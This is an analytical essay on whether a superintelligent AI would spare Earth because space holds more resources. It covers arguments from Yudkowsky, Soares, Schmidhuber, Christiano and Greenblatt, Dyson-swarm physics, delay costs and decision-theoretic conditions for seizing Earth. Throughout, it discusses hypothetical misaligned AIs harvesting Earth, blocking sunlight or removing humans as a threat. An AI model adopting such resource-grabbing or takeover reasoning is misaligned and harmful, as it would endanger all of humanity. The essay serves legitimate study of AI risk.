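# Would a superintelligence leave Earth alone because space has more resources?

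## The argument and its versions

Many researchers who study AI risk fear that a very capable AI, pursuing some goal of its own, would eventually take the land, energy and raw materials that people need to live. Some sceptics reply that it would have no reason to, because the Sun, the other planets and the asteroids hold vastly more matter and energy than Earth. An AI clever enough to threaten humanity would presumably be clever enough to reach those resources, the sceptics argue, so it would go to space and leave people alone.

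Most of the discussion of this argument has taken place in forum posts, books, talks and recorded debates. Its proponents give different reasons. Some point to the size of the solar system, while others say that space is a better home for machines. The best-known forecaster of an AI exodus does not promise that humans will be safe.

The reply concerns a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including science, engineering and strategy. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth matters because an AI that wrote brilliant software but could not design a rocket or a mine would have to stay on Earth.

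A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Such an AI might hate people or be oddly fond of them, but this debate centres on the *indifferent* AI, which gives human survival no weight. An indifferent AI could end human life without any hostility. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the worry that most goals require a great deal of energy and computing infrastructure, so at some point the AI would divert resources from human use, for instance by covering the planet's surface with data centres and power plants. In an older illustration, reportedly from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI turns the entire solar system into a computer to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

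Discussions of the argument often mention a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light (some writers say "Dyson sphere" or "Dyson shell"). The swarm would give its owner far more power than any planet could supply. It would also block Earth's sunlight, unless the builder left a gap.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning is short:

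1. Almost all the matter and energy that a superintelligence could reach lies off Earth.
2. So Earth is worth almost nothing to a superintelligence.
3. So a superintelligence will leave Earth alone.

The opening premise is true, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it. But most of the resources in our neighbourhood of space are in the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, which argues that machines will largely consume the Sun within the next 10,000 years, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI could therefore take the sunlight that keeps Earth warm and feeds its plants without touching Earth itself.

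Earth holds a tiny share of the available resources, but that alone doesn't show that it is worth almost nothing to a superintelligence. The *marginal value* of Earth's resources, meaning how much one more unit would help achieve a goal, depends on the goal. A limited amount of resources can fully meet a *satiable* goal, so Earth would be worth nothing to an AI with such a goal once it had enough. More resources always serve an *unbounded* goal better, so Earth would be worth something to an AI with that kind of goal. Unless it had a reason to hold back, the AI would take even a small gain.

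In this argument, "leave" could mean that an AI departs from Earth or that it spares Earth, and neither implies the other. An AI might strip Earth of resources before departing, or stay for years without doing any damage. The comforting conclusion requires that the AI spare Earth, but the abundance of resources in space supports, at most, the prediction that it will depart.

The abundance of resources in space supports the prediction that the AI will expand into space, not that it will leave Earth. A person who emigrates has to give up living at home, but software can run in many places at once, and a machine economy can open a mine on an asteroid without closing one in Chile. The AI can therefore have both Earth and the rest of the solar system, and anyone who thinks it will decline one of them needs to explain why.

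Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 83: The Mask Comes Off*, an issue of his AI newsletter, argues that people depend on many details of how the matter around them is arranged. If much smarter agents begin rearranging matter on a large scale, those details will persist only if something keeps them in place. He therefore doesn't treat human survival as a baseline that holds until something specific goes wrong, and he rejects some sceptics' view that those who predict catastrophe must show why an AI with access to space would bother with Earth. One can doubt that the rearranging will ever reach such a scale, but if it does, Mowshowitz seems right that Earth's small size would not protect its atmosphere.

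### Size alone

The simplest version of the argument relies only on the size of the solar system. By one account, it is common among "effective accelerationists". *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a forum post, describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as an irreverent Twitter movement that opposes attempts to regulate AI development.

The account comes from an opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent writers on the danger of human extinction from AI. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* began as a Twitter thread, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published it on its blog on 23 September 2024. The thread replied to a tweet that the essay neither reproduces nor attributes. According to Yudkowsky, the tweet's author argued that superintelligences will have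 no use for Earth's resources because the solar system or galaxy is large. By his account, the author also expressly denied that anyone could build concern for humans into an AI, so the argument relied only on the size of the solar system.

Yudkowsky calls the argument "standard" among e/accs but gives one example, and a commenter on the essay asked for links to the people he was refuting. It is unclear how many accelerationists believe the argument in this bare form.

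As he describes it, this version assumes nothing about the AI's goals. Its proponents offer it as reassurance, because if it worked, superintelligence would be safe to build even if nobody ever learned how to control what an AI wants. But it would then have to hold for every goal, including the unbounded goals of an indifferent AI. Yudkowsky objects that such an AI does slightly better by capturing all of the Sun's output than by leaving a gap in its swarm. It has no reason to leave a gap for Earth unless it cares about something that lives there.

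Mowshowitz restates the sceptics' claim as the idea that AIs will leave Earth alone because they would give up little by doing so. What an AI would give up by sparing Earth is the same as what it would gain by taking it. The restatement makes it easier to see the missing premise, which is that the AI must want to spare Earth before it will give up even a little to do so.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that once an AI does care about people, the size of the solar system no longer matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that already falls on Earth, would sustain the metabolism of all eight billion people. (That figure leaves out the farms and the climate that feed them.) His claim about size seems right only if the AI cares a great deal. If it cares only a little, size matters a lot, because it might give up a billionth of its resources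 but not a tenth. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, both AI safety researchers, base their much stronger case for human survival on the possibility that an AI would care a little.

A commenter on the essay offered a more careful argument, which weighs the benefits of an attack against its drawbacks. Killing people for their atoms would gain an AI very little, the commenter reasoned, because other raw materials are almost perfect substitutes. The victims would also fight back, laws and norms would stand in the way, and other AIs might learn to distrust the killer. However powerful it is, a rational agent doesn't act when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, even if both are tiny. The commenter therefore thought it unlikely, "or at least" not obvious, that a superintelligence would attack.

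This version is stronger, since it could hold for an AI with unbounded goals. But it relies on human resistance, working institutions and wary rivals to protect Earth, and the resources of space matter only because they keep the benefit of an attack low. Other participants replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no effort or risk. The commenter's comparison also fits killing people better than it fits blocking their sunlight. An AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors would darken Earth without attacking anyone, and it would have to give up energy to avoid doing so. Humans could still try to stop the construction, so it might carry some risk for the AI, but a different risk from the one the commenter considered.

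### A better home for machines

Zeljko Svedic's version of the argument is based on what machines need rather than on the amount of resources in space. He argues that a superintelligence would prefer to live in space because cold, vacuum and constant sunlight suit machines. On Earth, by contrast, air and water corrode metal, and solar panels are in darkness half the time.

This version requires few assumptions about the AI's goals, since any AI runs on hardware and some places suit hardware better than others. It also gives the best reason to expect the AI to leave, because it identifies a drawback to Earth as well as an attraction elsewhere. But it leaves the same gap as before, because an agent may take resources from a place where it would rather not live. Oil companies drill in the North Sea, though almost nobody would choose to live there, and a superintelligence that disliked conditions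 on Earth could still send mining machines. Moving into orbit would not remove the conflict over sunlight either, because the constant sunlight that makes space attractive to machines includes the small share that would otherwise reach Earth. To conclude that Earth would be unharmed, one must also assume that the AI wants nothing it could fetch from Earth and will not block Earth's sunlight.

### Schmidhuber's expanding AIs

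Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, has publicly told a version of this story for years. At WIRED2016, he predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and that AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, whose headline conflates the two dates. He said, "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok."

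He gave his reason more fully in a keynote to the AI for Good summit in June 2017, which TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) summarises. He argued that AIs will notice that most resources lie in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere", since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He therefore expected them to set their own goals and expand where humans cannot follow, travelling as radio signals and covering the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. By April 2023, in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he had added an argument from selection. On this argument, building larger AIs in greater numbers takes matter and energy, so most AIs will need to move to wherever these are plentiful, and any that stay behind "won't have an impact".

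Schmidhuber's claim is plausible for the cosmos as a whole, because an AI that confined itself to one planet would soon be a negligible part of all AI. But it doesn't show that Earth would be left alone. Schmidhuber says only that "most" AIs would leave. Those that stay may have no impact on the galaxy, but they could still greatly affect the people living near them, and even a tiny fraction of all AIs could be more than enough to take over the planet.

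Readers often take him to mean that AIs will have little interest in humans. His remark that humans won't play a big role supports that reading, but he has also said nearly the opposite. In interview excerpts that organism.earth collects, he expects AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. He also says that the near future will centre on humans and that AIs will later spread "from the biosphere" through the solar system and beyond, but he doesn't suggest that they will leave Earth. Scientific curiosity could give an AI some reason to keep its makers around, though a shaky one. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI explaining to humanity that simulations would serve its research just as well as a preserved Earth and use far less energy.

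Schmidhuber offers all this as a forecast. He told the 2017 audience that humans will not remain the crown of creation but can find beauty in being part of a grander process. This consolation does not imply that anyone survives. His assumptions about goals count against the reassuring reading, because the AIs that come to dominate in his account are the ones that keep gathering resources to build more AIs, and such AIs would have a use for Earth too. This is a general difficulty for the argument. The more strongly the pursuit of resources drives AIs into space, the harder it is to explain why they would leave Earth alone.

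### An AI that stays underground

In one variant, the AI stays on Earth. Jared Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, a paper mainly about a brain-inspired design for AI, suggests that an AI would be content with Earth's crust, mantle and core. As in the argument from space, the reasoning is that humans leave so much matter unused that the AI has no need of the part they use.

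This variant is reassuring only if the AI would be "content". Reser assumes that its goal is satiable, or at least that a planet's interior can satisfy it. On that assumption, almost any large store of matter would do, so the argument does not depend on the size of space. Without it, the proposal is alarming, because an AI working beneath the Earth's crust would be much closer to people than one among the asteroids. This variant therefore depends more heavily than the others on the AI's goals, specifically on whether it stops when it has enough.

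The entrepreneur George Hotz and the chemist Ugo Bardi have their own versions of the argument, which depend on where a growing machine economy could expand most easily.

### What evidence could decide it

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect, and different parts of it bear on different steps of the argument. Physical calculations can show how small Earth's share of the solar system is, what an AI would give up by leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm, and whether heavy industry nearby would unintentionally freeze or overheat the planet. These calculations provide the most reliable numbers in the debate. They establish how much an AI would lose by sparing Earth, but not whether it would accept that loss.

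Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth alone depends on its goals. Theoretical work can show which kinds of goals make even a tiny gain worth taking, and whether an AI with modest goals would keep them as it became more capable. Tests of current AI systems can add evidence by checking whether they stop once a task is done or continue beyond what it requires. However, a system that stops in a test may not do so when it can act freely across the solar system.

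Even if Earth's resources would eventually be trivial to an AI, it would have to start with Earth's mines, power stations and launch sites, and it could do a great deal of damage before it built its first factory on an asteroid. Models of industrial growth and launch costs help show how long this early period might last and how much strain the AI would put on Earth during it.

History and economics offer cases in which the strong could easily have spared the weak, such as rich people dealing with small requests, conquerors with native peoples, and humans with wildlife. These cases are the only record of how powerful agents treat weaker ones whose land or resources are a small part of the whole. But the powerful agents in them are all human, with human sympathies and limits, and it is not obvious whether a superintelligence would be more or less likely to spare the weak. Experts estimating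 whether a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly have to consider all of this, and they disagree widely.

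## Physical arithmetic: Earth's share and the price of sparing it

An AI that spared Earth would give up some sunlight, matter and time. We can use physics to quantify each loss, and they differ in size far more than the phrase "Earth is trivial" suggests.

### Sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth intercepts only as much of it as a flat disc with Earth's radius *R* would, and the disc has an area of πR². Earth's share is therefore

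πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The philosopher Toby Ord gives matching rounded values of 4 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Yudkowsky's essay on sparing Earth's sunlight uses the correct fraction, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he got from a chatbot and checked only to the nearest power of ten.

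This share is the least sunlight a Dyson swarm could lose by leaving a gap for Earth. A simple hole would lose more, because the Sun is a wide disc in Earth's sky and the hole has to be big enough for the whole disc to be visible from Earth. In a single layer of collectors at 0.3 AU (an AU, or astronomical unit, is Earth's distance from the Sun), the hole would have to cover about 3 parts in 100,000 of the layer. Most of the light passing through it would miss Earth. Collectors placed further out, around the edge of the beam, could catch that stray light and bring the loss back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The usual figure therefore assumes a design that recovers the stray light, though the loss is small even without one.

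### Matter

Earth's share of the solar system's matter depends heavily on what you count. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and about 0.2% of the planets' combined mass. But Jupiter and Saturn make up more than 90% of the planetary total, and they are mostly hydrogen and helium. A builder who wants iron, silicon and magnesium would look first to the four rocky planets, where Earth is about half of the combined mass and Venus is most of the rest.

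The asteroids, which sceptics often suggest as the alternative, don't change this much. The whole asteroid belt has about 0.04% of Earth's mass. Asteroids do have the advantage that their weak gravity makes it easy to carry material away. But they could not supply a really large project. The solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, designed a partial swarm of solar cells that would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, more than fifty times the mass of the belt. A builder of that swarm would have to take apart something the size of a planet or a large moon. (Collectors closer to the Sun would need less material, since the area to cover shrinks with the square of the distance.)

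Taking Earth apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules to overcome its gravity, which is roughly a week of the Sun's total output. An AI with a complete swarm could supply that much energy, but by then it might have a better source of material. A little over 1% of the Sun consists of elements heavier than helium, and these have about ten times the mass of all the planets together. If the AI could lift this material out of the Sun, Earth would again be a tiny part of the supply. If it could not, leaving Earth whole would mean giving up half of the most convenient rock and metal in the solar system, which is much harder to call trivial than giving up Earth's sunlight.

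### What it would cost to keep people alive

An AI could keep humans alive without keeping Earth as it is. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt ranks three options by the resources they would take. Keeping people only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains running on computers, would take the least. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the living planet would take the most. He guesses that uploads might take something like a trillionth of the AIs' eventual resources and that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth. Not everyone would accept uploading as survival, and Greenblatt counts it as a death if the person did not consent and would object on reflection.

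Merely storing everyone as data would take very little material. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would take 100 terabytes. The densest memory they can reasonably imagine is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as the ones and zeros, holding 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Records of eight billion brains would fit into about 130 grams of it. At the storage density of DNA, which they consider more plausible, the same data would weigh about 7 kg.

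But people in storage don't think or feel anything, so a fairer estimate includes the computing power needed to run them. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives 10¹⁷ operations per second as a typical estimate for a human brain and 10⁴² for a computer that uses the full output of a star. On those numbers, running all of humanity would take 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one star's computing power. Both inputs are rough, and the larger one assumes nanotechnology that nobody has built. Even if the result is a thousand times too low, running everyone would take less than a trillionth of the star's computing power.

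Keeping people in biological bodies would take less than three times the power of running them as uploads, counting only metabolism. Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts for eight billion people is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Food, air, heating and walls add to this. By Ord's count, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output, which already supports everybody's farms, homes and factories, with the help of sunlight on the fields. A very generous shelter might use 100 kilowatts per person, a thousand times what the body itself needs.

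| What the AI keeps | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone as running uploads | about 0.3 trillion watts | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Everyone's bodily metabolism | 0.8 trillion watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Everyone in shelters, at 100 kW each | 800 trillion watts | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 170,000 trillion watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Preserving the planet takes over two hundred times as much sunlight as the generous shelters do. So an AI that cared only about keeping people alive, and wanted to do it with little sunlight, would have a reason to put them in shelters and use the rest of Earth for something else.

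Christiano's estimate covers a similar range of fractions. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, he guesses that an AI could get between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing humans. The table gives shares of one star's output, while Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind everything the AI could ever obtain, which might include billions of galaxies, so their fractions aren't directly comparable to the table's. Even all of Earth's sunlight, let alone 800 gigawatts, would be a negligible share of that total. Their fractions are as high as they are because they also include what the AI would lose through delay.

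### The cost of delay

An AI that wanted to keep Earth livable would have to hold back its early industry, since the fastest possible growth would overheat or otherwise wreck the planet. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that this delay would be the AI's main sacrifice. Preserving Earth would require a larger sacrifice, but he doesn't estimate the delay. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who share MIRI's view that AI will advance suddenly should expect a delay of hours or days.

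Delay puts resources out of reach because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies are constantly passing the point beyond which nothing sent from here could ever reach them. The *reachable universe* consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach. Ord calculates that, for a probe travelling at the speed of light, it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains around 20 billion galaxies.

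The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion, and it amounts to about three galaxies per year. A month's delay would therefore forfeit about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, or one part in 66 billion. On average, this is a quarter of a galaxy. (In practice, as Ord notes, galaxies slip out of reach in clumps, so most months would cost nothing and a few would cost a great many.)

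These losses are enormous in absolute terms. Ord puts the number of reachable stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, and *A Map of the Universe* independently estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. By the second estimate, a month's delay loses about 30 billion stars and a year's delay about 360 billion.

The losses from delay are also very easy to make up for. Slower probes reach a smaller region, but Ord finds that delay shrinks that region by almost the same proportion at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. A slightly faster fleet could therefore cancel out a late start. For probes travelling at half the speed of light, an extra millimetre per second would more than compensate for a month's delay.

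By the same arithmetic, Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth of the reachable universe corresponds to a delay of about two days to five and a half years. Greenblatt's month falls within that range, which supports his view that the delay needed to keep people physically alive would probably shrink the reachable universe by well under a billionth.

Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight would delay an AI that wants the whole reachable universe by far less than this. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch probes towards all of it. The gap would add about ten microseconds to the time needed to collect that energy. A month is some 270 billion times as long. For such an AI, nearly all of the loss from sparing Earth would come from having to slow down at the start.

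For an AI whose ambitions end at the solar system, the order reverses, and leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight loses more energy than a month's delay. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. Keeping the gap open throughout would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output over that time, or more than two years' worth. That is nearly thirty times the loss from a month's delay, though both are tiny fractions of the total.

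Some assumptions could greatly change how much an AI would lose by waiting. Ord's figures rely on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and he warns that they may not hold if that model is wrong. Without acceleration, waiting might put few galaxies or none permanently out of reach. An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it hoped to gain by about 0.4%, hundreds of millions of times more than the loss of galaxies would. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the cases in which a slight wish to keep humans alive would not be enough. Competition could also increase the loss, because an AI that paused for a month might lose much of its share to a rival that did not, even if the two together lost almost nothing.

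Sparing people could also be risky for an AI. Bostrom argues that, for someone who wants to fill the universe with worthwhile lives, cutting the risk of total failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An AI with equally large ambitions would face the same trade-off. If letting people live raised its chance of losing everything by just one in a billion, that would be as bad for it as a delay of five and a half years. Soares argues that humans pose this kind of risk because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another, and that dismantling them would probably be easier than guarding against it.

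Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every human would take far less than a trillionth. This seems right for an AI that already controls everything, but it is less convincing for one still fighting for control, which may have no resources to spare for guards.

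### Would Earth freeze behind a Dyson swarm?

The energy an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight matters only if losing that sunlight would do serious harm. Soares is only partly right when he writes that the biosphere, if the AI doesn't burn it for fuel first, "will freeze over when the AI wraps the sun in a dyson sphere" or tears the Sun apart.

A computer or factory that runs on sunlight eventually turns all the energy it uses into *waste heat*, which it must radiate away to avoid melting. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that the star's full power must still leave the system because energy is conserved. A swarm of collectors in steady use therefore gives off about as much power as the Sun did, but as infrared radiation instead of visible light.

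If a complete swarm orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and radiated infrared evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power as it does now. It would absorb more of that power, because it reflects about 30% of sunlight but very little infrared. A simple energy balance, ignoring the atmosphere, gives an average temperature of 278 K (5 °C), compared with 255 K for Earth today on the same basis. The real surface is now about 15 °C because greenhouse gases let sunlight in and slow the escape of infrared. They would warm the surface much less if the incoming energy were also infrared, because the upper air would absorb a lot of it before it reached the ground. The surface would therefore be cold but not frozen, perhaps averaging a few degrees above freezing, though a proper climate model could shift this estimate by many degrees.

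Earth would freeze if the AI sent enough of the Sun's energy elsewhere. It might store the energy or use it to launch probes or lift matter out of the Sun. In the same simple balance, diverting 10% of the Sun's power would lower Earth's average temperature to about −2 °C, diverting half would lower it to −39 °C, and diverting 90% would lower it to −117 °C. Dismantling the Sun would take as much energy as it now emits in tens of millions of years, so that project could absorb nearly all the power for a very long time. The AI could also freeze Earth without diverting anything, by pointing its radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit.

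A swarm that extends beyond Earth's orbit creates the opposite problem. Its temperature depends mainly on its radius and the star's brightness, as *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) notes, and larger spheres are cooler. A complete sphere at Earth's distance would be about 394 K (121 °C). That agrees with the "few-hundred-Kelvin" glow that *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) predicts. The same paper elsewhere gives 255 K for a sphere of this size, which is too low.

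Machines get more useful work out of sunlight if they release their waste heat at a lower temperature, so an AI has a reason to build outwards. Radiating all the Sun's power at 300 K (27 °C) takes a sphere about 1.7 AU in radius, which would enclose Earth. Earth would then be surrounded by walls at 27 °C, and any sunlight that still reached it would heat it further. Going down to 150 K would require a sphere reaching past Jupiter, and would raise the theoretical limit on useful work only from about 95% to 97%. The second paper in the same series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), makes the general point that colder radiators bring smaller and smaller gains while the engineering gets rapidly harder, and so predicts that builders will stop well above the lowest possible temperature. If an AI did go that far, and moved the heat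 outwards without warming Earth on the way, Earth could freeze after all.

Peters studied how swarms of solar cells would affect Earth. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, he found that a large complete sphere would heat Earth by 140 K, while small spheres inside Earth's orbit would either run too hot to work well or take too much of Earth's sunlight. His partial swarm at 2.13 AU would capture 4% of the Sun's power as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. But it covers only 22% of the sphere at that distance, as pv magazine reports, and an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have no reason to stop at 22%.

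A gap for sunlight would not be enough to spare Earth if the rest of the swarm were heating the planet. Peters concludes that Earth would then need some system of temperature control. Unless the surroundings were very hot, pumping away all the heat that Earth absorbs should take no more power than Earth's sunlight itself. The sunlight and the pumping power together would then stay below about one part in a billion of the Sun's output, but the AI would have to maintain the system for as long as it wanted Earth to stay alive.

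If the swarm blocked the Sun completely, plants would die in any of these cases. Photosynthesis runs on visible light, and an object at a few hundred kelvin emits practically none. Crops and ocean plankton would fail even if Earth stayed warm, and the animals that depend on them would starve. People could last only as long as they had stored food or could power artificial light. Soares is therefore right that a complete swarm would kill nearly everything on Earth, though darkness is more certain than cold to be the cause.

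### Price and willingness to pay

Each of these losses is a small fraction of what an AI could have, but none is zero, and whether the fraction is what matters depends on the AI's goals. A month's delay would lose one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe, which is also tens of billions of stars. A commenter under Greenblatt's post objects that even a single galaxy would be very useful to an AI that wanted to use every galaxy, however many others it had. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means caring enough to actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of the total. The fraction and the absolute amount are both accurate, but more precise figures for sunlight or galaxies couldn't settle whether a given AI would accept the loss, just as knowing that a billionaire could easily afford the $77 in Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't settle whether he would give it away.

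## Theory of goals: when an agent takes both Earth and space

Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims should choose, can show which aims are compatible with leaving Earth alone, and how much an AI would have to care about Earth before it let sunlight keep reaching the planet. It cannot predict what a superintelligence would want.

### Earth and space together

An AI could take both Earth and space, so it would not need to choose the one with more resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would only need to know whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reply, that the AI can take both, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

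*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that living things hold roughly 10⁸ joules of usable energy per square metre of land, about ten times the sunlight that falls there in a day. Over all of Earth's land, that is about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to power humanity at Ord's 12 trillion watts for some forty years. A complete Dyson swarm would collect the same amount in forty microseconds. Burning wood yields more energy than gathering it takes, so the biosphere passes Soares's test whether or not an AI already has the Sun, but its energy would matter far more to an AI that was just starting out.

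While machines are scarce, sending them to Earth might keep them from more useful work elsewhere. But an AI that can build more machines doesn't have to choose between its best site and its second best. Rich ore in one place may delay the mining of poorer ore in another, but someone will eventually mine the poorer ore too if it is worth the effort.

### The condition for taking Earth

All this fits into one condition. An AI does better by taking an extra resource when

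U(R + r) − U(R) > c + v

Here *r* is the resources the AI would gain from Earth, and *R* is all the other resources it controls. *U* measures how well a given amount of resources serves its goal. *c* is what the AI would lose in the process of taking *r*, and *v* is the value it places on leaving Earth as it is. Both are measured on the same scale as *U*. For an indifferent AI, *v* is zero.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options never worsen the best outcome an agent can expect, as long as its old options remain available and are no worse than before. The extra options may not improve that outcome, however. In practice, acquiring something also takes time and may provoke a response, so *c* should include those effects.

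As an example, let *r* be the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of *R*, and consider four goals:

- An AI with a linear goal values every watt equally, as a maker of paperclips might.
- An AI with a logarithmic goal values each doubling of its power as much as the last.
- A bounded but always rising goal has a maximum that the AI approaches and never reaches. In this example, the AI is halfway there with *k* = 12 trillion watts, about what humanity controls today.
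- An AI with a satiable goal has fully achieved it at a threshold *T*, which in this example is no higher than *R*.

Each goal has its own scale, so the raw gains are hard to compare. The last column of the table therefore shows the gain from Earth's sunlight divided by the value the same AI would early on have placed on doubling its power from 12 to 24 trillion watts.

| Goal | U(x) | Gain from Earth's sunlight | Gain relative to the early doubling |
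|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x / R | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 14,000 |
| Logarithmic | ln x | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bounded but always rising | x / (x + k) | 1.4 × 10⁻²³ | 9 × 10⁻²³ |
| Satiable, T no higher than R | x / T up to T, then 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that each AI also cares about leaving Earth its sunlight, as much as it once cared about that early doubling, and that this concern doesn't fade as the AI grows richer. The linear AI takes the sunlight, because the gain is worth 14,000 times more to it than its concern for Earth. The logarithmic AI leaves the sunlight, because its concern for Earth outweighs the gain by more than a billion to one. The bounded AI also leaves it, by a margin of about 10²² to one. A small competing value is therefore much easier to satisfy when each extra watt adds less to an AI's goal than the one before.

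An AI with no value that favors sparing Earth would take any net gain from using it, whether its goal is linear, logarithmic or bounded. Capturing Earth's sunlight would probably take few resources. Sparing Earth might take more, because leaving a gap among the solar collectors without wasting any other light requires extra engineering.

Curvature also changes how an AI responds to risk. To take Earth, the linear AI would accept up to a 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing everything, but the bounded AI would accept at most about 1.4 × 10⁻²³. This makes the bounded AI less likely to attack anyone who could fight back. But by the same arithmetic, it would give up much of its wealth to remove a tiny threat to the rest. If it regarded people as such a threat, perhaps because they might build a rival AI, it would have a reason to act against them even if it didn't want Earth's sunlight.

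### What the theorems prove

Most of the theory behind the non-exclusivity reply goes back to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AIs with almost any goal would develop the same "basic AI drives". They would try to keep themselves running, preserve their current goals and gather resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Bostrom later called this idea *instrumental convergence*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions, especially where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For instance, an AI might change its own goals so that it always honoured contracts, if that made others more willing to deal with it.

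Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the claim about resources into theorems, partly to answer an early version of the argument from space. The physicist Frank Tipler had asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and its goal is the sum of these values. It is indifferent to a region if it values all possible final states there equally. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns any resources it borrows and also produces something new. Their example is solar panels, which eventually recover the energy used to make them.

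If an agent can get a cheap lunch from a region it is indifferent to, without disrupting its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans includes taking it. This result is weak because other equally good plans might leave the region alone. Under a stronger theorem, every best plan takes resources from the region if those resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. Under a further theorem, an agent that cares about the region only up to some limit still takes the resources if the improvement elsewhere exceeds that limit, which is the condition above with the limit as *v*.

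Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It tries to get as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to a region, it burns everything there except perhaps one cell. If it values a region, it still doesn't leave it alone, because it converts the 0s to 1s or burns them. They conclude that "it is not sufficient to argue that there is much more energy available elsewhere". A sceptic must show that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields.

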